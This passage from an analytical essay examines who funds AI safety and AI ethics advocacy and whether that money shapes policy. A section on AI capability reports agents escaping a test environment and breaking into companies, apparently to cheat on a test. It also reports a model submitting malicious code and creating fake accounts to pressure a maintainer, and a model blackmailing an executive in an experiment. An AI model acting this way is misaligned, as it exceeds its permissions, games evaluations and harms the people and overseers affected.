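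The study gives a plausible account of how a small field's views can come to sound like a consensus. It can't show that the assumptions are wrong, or that the researchers would have reached other conclusions with other funding. Cancer research also has prizes, fellowships and a shared sense of urgency, but AI safety was unusual in depending on so few donors.

POLITICO's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows, who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon paid their salaries, as American law allows. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich,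 Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

The think tanks received much more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology got $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND, which advises the government on defence and many other subjects, got $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The giving has continued, and in early 2025 Open Philanthropy budgeted about $40 million for a single call for proposals in technical safety research.

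One episode comes close to showing the whole route from money to policy. In April 2023, when RAND received its first grant of the year, its researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the draft was not final and that the money had no bearing on its recommendations. In September, Alstott testified to a Senate panel about the existential risks of AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

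The funders responded to most of these criticisms. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technical fellows in Congress. Some of the senators' offices played down the fellows' importance. Young's office said his fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about computer chips.

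The denial about screening is hard to reconcile with a document last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it added that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot's better defence was that Congress has too few technical staff of its own, and that without them corporate lobbyists would overpower it. Critics of the fellowships also blame the shortage. But having someone else pay the salaries does not make the arrangement neutral. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

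### The donors' stake in Anthropic

Tallinn led an early $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz joined it. The donors and the company also had personal ties. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had joined the trust that helps govern the company.

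Moskovitz told POLITICO that he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to deal with the dangers of powerful AI, and that any returns would go "entirely" to his philanthropic work. Levine added that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the 2017 grant to OpenAI had not bought any shares. Moskovitz's pledge answers the charge that he wants to get richer, but his philanthropy still has a financial interest in Anthropic's success because its budget grows when the company's shares rise.

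Critics usually accuse the donors of promoting licensing to protect the companies they had backed. Altman did support licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition is some evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy was working for Anthropic's commercial benefit. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller developers alone, though that depends, as with Amodei's plan, on which models a law covers.

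Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, the overlap has extended well beyond two early investors. Leicht, writing before then, expected many safety-minded employees of AI companies to become very rich and to spend some of the money on politics. He warned that only a handful of advocacy groups were ready to receive it. The next generation of safety donors may therefore be largely people whose fortunes came from the companies they want to regulate. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has already grown too close to the companies and that humanists should take the lead instead.

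### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The ethics scholars' complaint assumes that legislators have limited attention for AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told POLITICO that a focus on existential danger would steer legislators away from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described a feeling that "we get one shot" before Congress loses interest in a technology.

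Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and rated how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

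This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but legislators do have limited time. A survey respondent can rate two dangers as serious, while a committee that holds a hearing on engineered viruses can't use the same afternoon for biased hiring software. The donors also exerted their influence mainly through staff and expert witnesses rather than headlines. A better test would be to count hearings, bills and staff hours before and after the money arrived, and compare them with those for other technologies.

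Leicht describes a 2026 case that further complicates the complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. The bill would have created federal safety rules for advanced AI and overridden many state laws. The advertisements ignored its safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations and school shootings. Safety money was now funding a campaign about present harms, perhaps because, as the experiments found, those harms worry voters more.

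### Has money changed a rule?

The evidence of access to policymakers is strong. Donors paid the salaries of people who worked for legislators, and the think tanks they funded briefed Congress. Several cases come close to proving that the money changed a rule, but none does, since that would also require knowing what the rule would have been without the money.

Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan, and his office said that he made his own decisions. Leicht nevertheless describes federal policy in 2026 as "a licensing regime by executive fiat". The administration treats effective altruism as an enemy, so Open Philanthropy's fellows probably did not lead it to that policy.

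President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a stronger example. It required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it was in effect until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. POLITICO reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, which had a large grant from a safety donor, had helped to draft the order. It is unclear how much the grant contributed to RAND's role. Matheny had overseen technology and national security policy in the same White House before he moved to RAND, and his former colleagues might have asked for his advice anyway.

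The appointment of David Sacks, a venture investor, as Trump's AI adviser may have achieved more for investors than the super PACs did. In December 2025, while Sacks was in that role and before the midterm primaries had begun, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. This gave Leading the Future part of what it wanted. The order served the investors' interests, but Trump might have favoured it without their donations.

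The advertisements against Trahan may also have had an effect. Transformer (2026) reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* that her revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force, which is the change the advertisements called for. But labour unions and child safety groups also opposed overriding state laws, and unions matter a great deal to a Democrat like Trahan.

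## How does this position differ from what the two camps say of each other?

Investors, safety advocates and ethics scholars all say other people's money distorts AI policy. They disagree about whose money does it, what it distorts, and whether advanced AI would still be dangerous if nobody profited from it.

| | Technology investors | AI safety advocates | AI ethics scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money distorts policy? | Effective altruist donors and the big labs | Investors and AI companies | Both |
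| What does it distort? | It spreads fear and leads to rules that shut out small firms | It blocks or weakens safety laws | It decides which harms get attention and helps companies avoid existing law |
| Is advanced AI itself the danger? | No, falling behind China is worse | Yes, if developers can't control it | Mostly no, the danger is what people and companies do with it |
| What should be done? | Few rules, set nationally | Audits, outside testing, a power to stop dangerous models | Disclosure, liability, protection for workers, limits on the business model |

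Investors and most of the scholars think people exaggerate the risk of extinction. Safety advocates and the scholars both want tighter control of AI companies. The scholars could therefore find allies in either camp, but they mostly refuse to look for them.

### The Sanders panel

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, whom many progressives admire for his long support of labour rights, hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI". His guests included the AI researcher David Krueger and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Krueger later told Democracy Now! of advanced AI, "We just don't know how to build it safely." Sanders compared AI to a runaway train and complained that governments had not agreed to a pause or to a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Tegmark was pleased with what he called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition".

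On 4 May, Bender and Hanna played clips of the event to Nathalie Maréchal, a policy director at Northeastern University, in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). They joked about it a lot but also made serious arguments.

Maréchal warned progressives against mistaking effective altruists for allies. She said Sanders rightly distrusts the big technology companies and effective altruists are fighting the technology right, so progressives conclude that effective altruists must be their friends. She called this the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy". She thought effective altruists' funding of congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks made the mistake easier. Bender added that anyone who followed the money would see that neither side represents most people on the planet.

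Sanders is an awkward example of this. Maréchal asked around Washington what had changed Sanders's mind, and nobody seemed to know. He may simply have believed the scientists he cited, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The donors are unelected, but most Americans in the *Politico* poll shared their worry.

Hanna had a better argument. Tegmark had told the panel that the world could enjoy the benefits of AI without building superintelligence. If the companies agreed to give it up, most of his objection would disappear, but the same few firms would still own the data centres and have the same influence over the government, which is what Hanna objects to.

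Maréchal and Bender also attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Maréchal said everyone understands that people decide whether to build and use a bomb, whereas the panel attributed the decisions to an imaginary machine and excused the companies. Bender objected that governments make promises about their own weapons in nuclear treaties, while an AI treaty would require them to control private firms. That is difficult but possible, since governments made private companies stop producing ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol.

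### One charge, opposite remedies

When David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, he meant that the big labs would write rules that small firms could not afford, and he wants fewer rules. Gebru used the same phrase on 1 October 2026, two days after President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Brockman among those present. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that such men advertise "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws, which she wants enforced.

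So Sacks uses "capture" for a rule he thinks should not exist, while Gebru uses it for a company's escape from an existing rule. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) use the term in Gebru's sense. They classified the ways large AI companies capture regulation and counted 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were shaping how people talk about AI and evading laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. They also recorded the arguments people use to excuse capture, and "regulation stifles innovation" was among the most frequent. Sacks's complaint about Amodei's plan resembles that argument, so under their classification his accusation of capture could itself be an excuse for capture. The count includes any such conduct the articles describe, whether or not it changed a law.

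Gebru's remedy has changed little since 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter, which Musk signed, cited *Stochastic Parrots*. The paper's listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied that the letter ignored harms that were already happening. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (Coldewey, 2023) reports that they wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* adds an end to exploitative labour practices. They also rejected the idea that the only choice was how fast to run the AI race, because companies had chosen to run it for profit.

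They were also suspicious of the letter's backers. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor.

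Others have since reached Gebru's conclusion about existing law. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies warn of catastrophe and then ask for solutions that would free them from ordinary law. Her examples are immunity from collusion rules, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a ban on state laws.

But the industry's critics think existing law is not enough. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed addictive products and knew they harmed children, and agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, said in Democracy Now!'s *Now Is the Time to Regulate AI Before It’s Too Late* (2026) that fines and lawsuits come too late, after people have been hurt. She wanted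 rules that reach "the root cause of the business model". AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* also calls for workers to organise against harmful uses of AI.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) departs further from Gebru. It compares American technology policy to software full of hasty patches, because the government keeps stretching laws that Congress wrote for other industries and never dealt with the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing, data brokers and app stores. It calls for Congress to rebuild the rules and create an expert agency, which is uncomfortably close to one of the things Teachout says the industry wants.

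Kak's objection seems right for harms that take years to prove, as Meta's did. Liability still helps if companies change their products in advance because they expect to pay. It works worst for the harms safety advocates fear most, since a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, and nobody can sue after an extinction. Anyone who thinks such harms are possible needs rules that apply before a company trains or releases a model.

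### Can a legislator reject both sides?

Legislators still have to vote on bills, even if scholars criticise both networks of donors. Leading the Future wants national rules to override state laws like the one Alex Bores co-wrote in New York, while Public First backed Bores. If both sides are simply wealthy people looking after themselves, it's hard to say why a voter should care whether that law survives, even though it can bind the companies only if it does.

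Hanna replies that a safety bill has a drawback even for people who like what is in it. She told her listeners that SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had "foreclosed a lot of other policy" on discrimination, labour, copyright and data transparency. She overstated this, since in the same month as the veto the governor signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Bender also said on the podcast that only one of the Senate's nine AI Insight Forums had dealt entirely with catastrophic risk. She was answering Sanders, who had said that the Senate never discussed it, but the figure also suggests that catastrophic risk did not keep the Senate from discussing other subjects.

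Maréchal reported that colleagues in progressive nonprofits want to make common cause with safety advocates, because the same policies might reduce both discrimination and extinction risk. She answered that this can't work, since the extinction risk is "made up". Her conclusion does not follow, because two groups can support the same policy even if one of them fears something that doesn't exist. Disclosure of training data, one of the demands in the 2023 reply, would also help an auditor looking for dangerous capabilities. The alliance would break down over measures that serve only one side, such as a pause on training, and over who decides which measure comes first.

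### Who pays the critics?

DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) lists the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations as donors, and DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* adds the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 more.

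In May 2026, Humanity AI, a fund shared by ten foundations, gave $500,000 each to DAIR and AI Now, and $3 million to a project led by Data & Society (Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). Both editors of the First Monday issue have ties to Data & Society. AI Now is separately to receive $2 million for work on national security (MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*).

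Some of this money comes from the technology industry. The fund's partners include the Omidyar Network, whose founder started eBay, and the Kapor Foundation, whose founder made his fortune in software and later co-founded a venture capital firm. A hostile writer could diagram these grants much as critics diagram effective altruism, showing a few wealthy donors, several institutes with a shared worldview, and people who move between them.

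When DAIR opened, Gebru wrote that offending a potential funder would put other people's jobs at risk as well as her own. The institute planned to earn part of its income from consulting, and the podcast asks its listeners for donations. In June 2026 she told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that the first thing American science needs is money that does not come from corporations or the military. DAIR's foundation grants meet that standard. Tallinn and Moskovitz held shares in a company that their grantees wanted to write rules for, which is a more direct conflict of interest than any known at DAIR.

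None of this shows whose claims are true. A funder's interest is a reason to check a claim harder, and it matters more when the claim is difficult to check. Other researchers could repeat Gebru and Buolamwini's measurements of face-analysis software, so it makes little difference who paid for them. A forecast that AI will kill everyone can't be checked that way, so readers have to rely much more on the forecaster's judgement, and the scholars have good reason to ask who pays. Bender was also making a forecast when she said on the podcast that superintelligence was "never gonna happen", and readers have to rely on her judgement too.

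Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI*, that the billionaires who fund AI have talked about fearing it for as long as they have been involved. She takes their message to be that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. This may well describe Musk, whom she remembers asking about it in 2015. It explains less about the safety advocates who want nobody, including themselves, to build such a system.

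### How much depends on what AI can do?

Bender calls the chatbot a parlour trick. On the podcast, she described AI agents as text generators that people have connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Events in 2026 make this view hard to accept.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

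The critics' two usual replies don't apply to the proofs. Hanna objects that the tests companies cite are a poor measure of real work, and gives the example of SWE-bench, a coding test on which the best score rose from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Bender adds that the answers may have been in the training data, but nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to copy. Bender also argues that readers imagine a mind behind fluent text, but Lean checks proofs mechanically.

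In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm, apparently to cheat on the test. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites an outside investigation which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. That same month, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no resulting harm. Two months earlier, Bender had dismissed as "interactive fiction" an experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive, but the agents in July attacked real companies.

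The podcast also mocked Krueger for saying that labs were using AI to automate their research, and Hanna asked for the evidence. METR supplied some in November, when it estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

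The scholars can still argue that people are responsible, because the intrusions followed from human decisions and mistakes. OpenAI ran its test with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic, which found three earlier intrusions of its own, said it had left its test environments unsealed because of a "misunderstanding". Slabe wants a new criminal offence for companies whose agents cause preventable harm, much like the demand in the 2023 reply. But a system capable only of parlour tricks would not have broken into anything, even in an unsealed environment. The companies' carelessness was serious because their systems could do damage.

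Much of the critique holds even if AI is much more capable than Bender thinks. She notes that face recognition can endanger people both when it is accurate and when it fails. She also describes translators who lost work and were then offered less money to correct machine translations. Better machine translation would weaken their position further. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot would act as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Bender objects that officials were avoiding a judgement voters had elected them to make, and a more capable chatbot would make that more tempting. Concentrated power is also a bigger worry if a few companies own machines that can do original mathematics.

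The claim that extinction risk is imaginary does depend on the low estimate, and so does much of the case against working with safety advocates, as well as the account of AI investment as money spent on an illusion. Gebru told Duran that when journalists ask how she knows there are no machine gods, she answers that she is not the one they should be asking. That reply was fair while the companies had only promises to show, but it is weaker now.

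### Critics who take long-term risk seriously

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, shares most of the scholars' concerns but not their estimate of AI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, including those from more powerful systems, but objects to making AGI the sole focus. They accept that people who study present harms and those who study future harms could learn from each other.

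They blame longtermist arithmetic for obstructing efforts to address present injustices, because no present injustice can outweigh an almost unlimited number of future people. The probability of extinction in these calculations usually comes from asking experts about something that has never happened, unlike the known odds of a coin toss. The calculations also favour simple causes. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights abuses could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They find this path to collapse about as plausible as a misaligned AI, but longtermists give it less attention because it is harder to model.

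This position is stronger than calling the risk made up, because a new proof or break-in does not weaken it. But it does not answer safety advocates who expect a catastrophe within a few years and whose case does not depend on future generations. Müller and Spielkamp also claim that longtermists prefer to focus on risks that don't threaten companies' profits. That was easier to believe before safety advocates began asking for governments to have the power to block a model's release.

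Their own remedies are modest and practical. AlgorithmWatch is developing assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights, and is willing to borrow forecasting methods for them. It also tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and found that the safeguards failed to recognise and protect regional candidates.

Torres differs from Bender in another way. In 2023, Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quoted Torres saying that longtermists had promoted AGI as a saviour, persuaded billionaires to build it, and then panicked at the speed of progress. On the podcast, Maréchal described a more recent essay in which Torres classifies kinds of pro-extinction thinking, including the wish to replace humanity with machines while a few billionaires upload their minds. Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need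 to Know* (2026) makes a similar argument about a "cult of AI" whose members now hold power. Torres and Maréchal both suggest that influential people might welcome the end of humanity, which is a reason to take the subject seriously even if one doubts that the machines will ever work.
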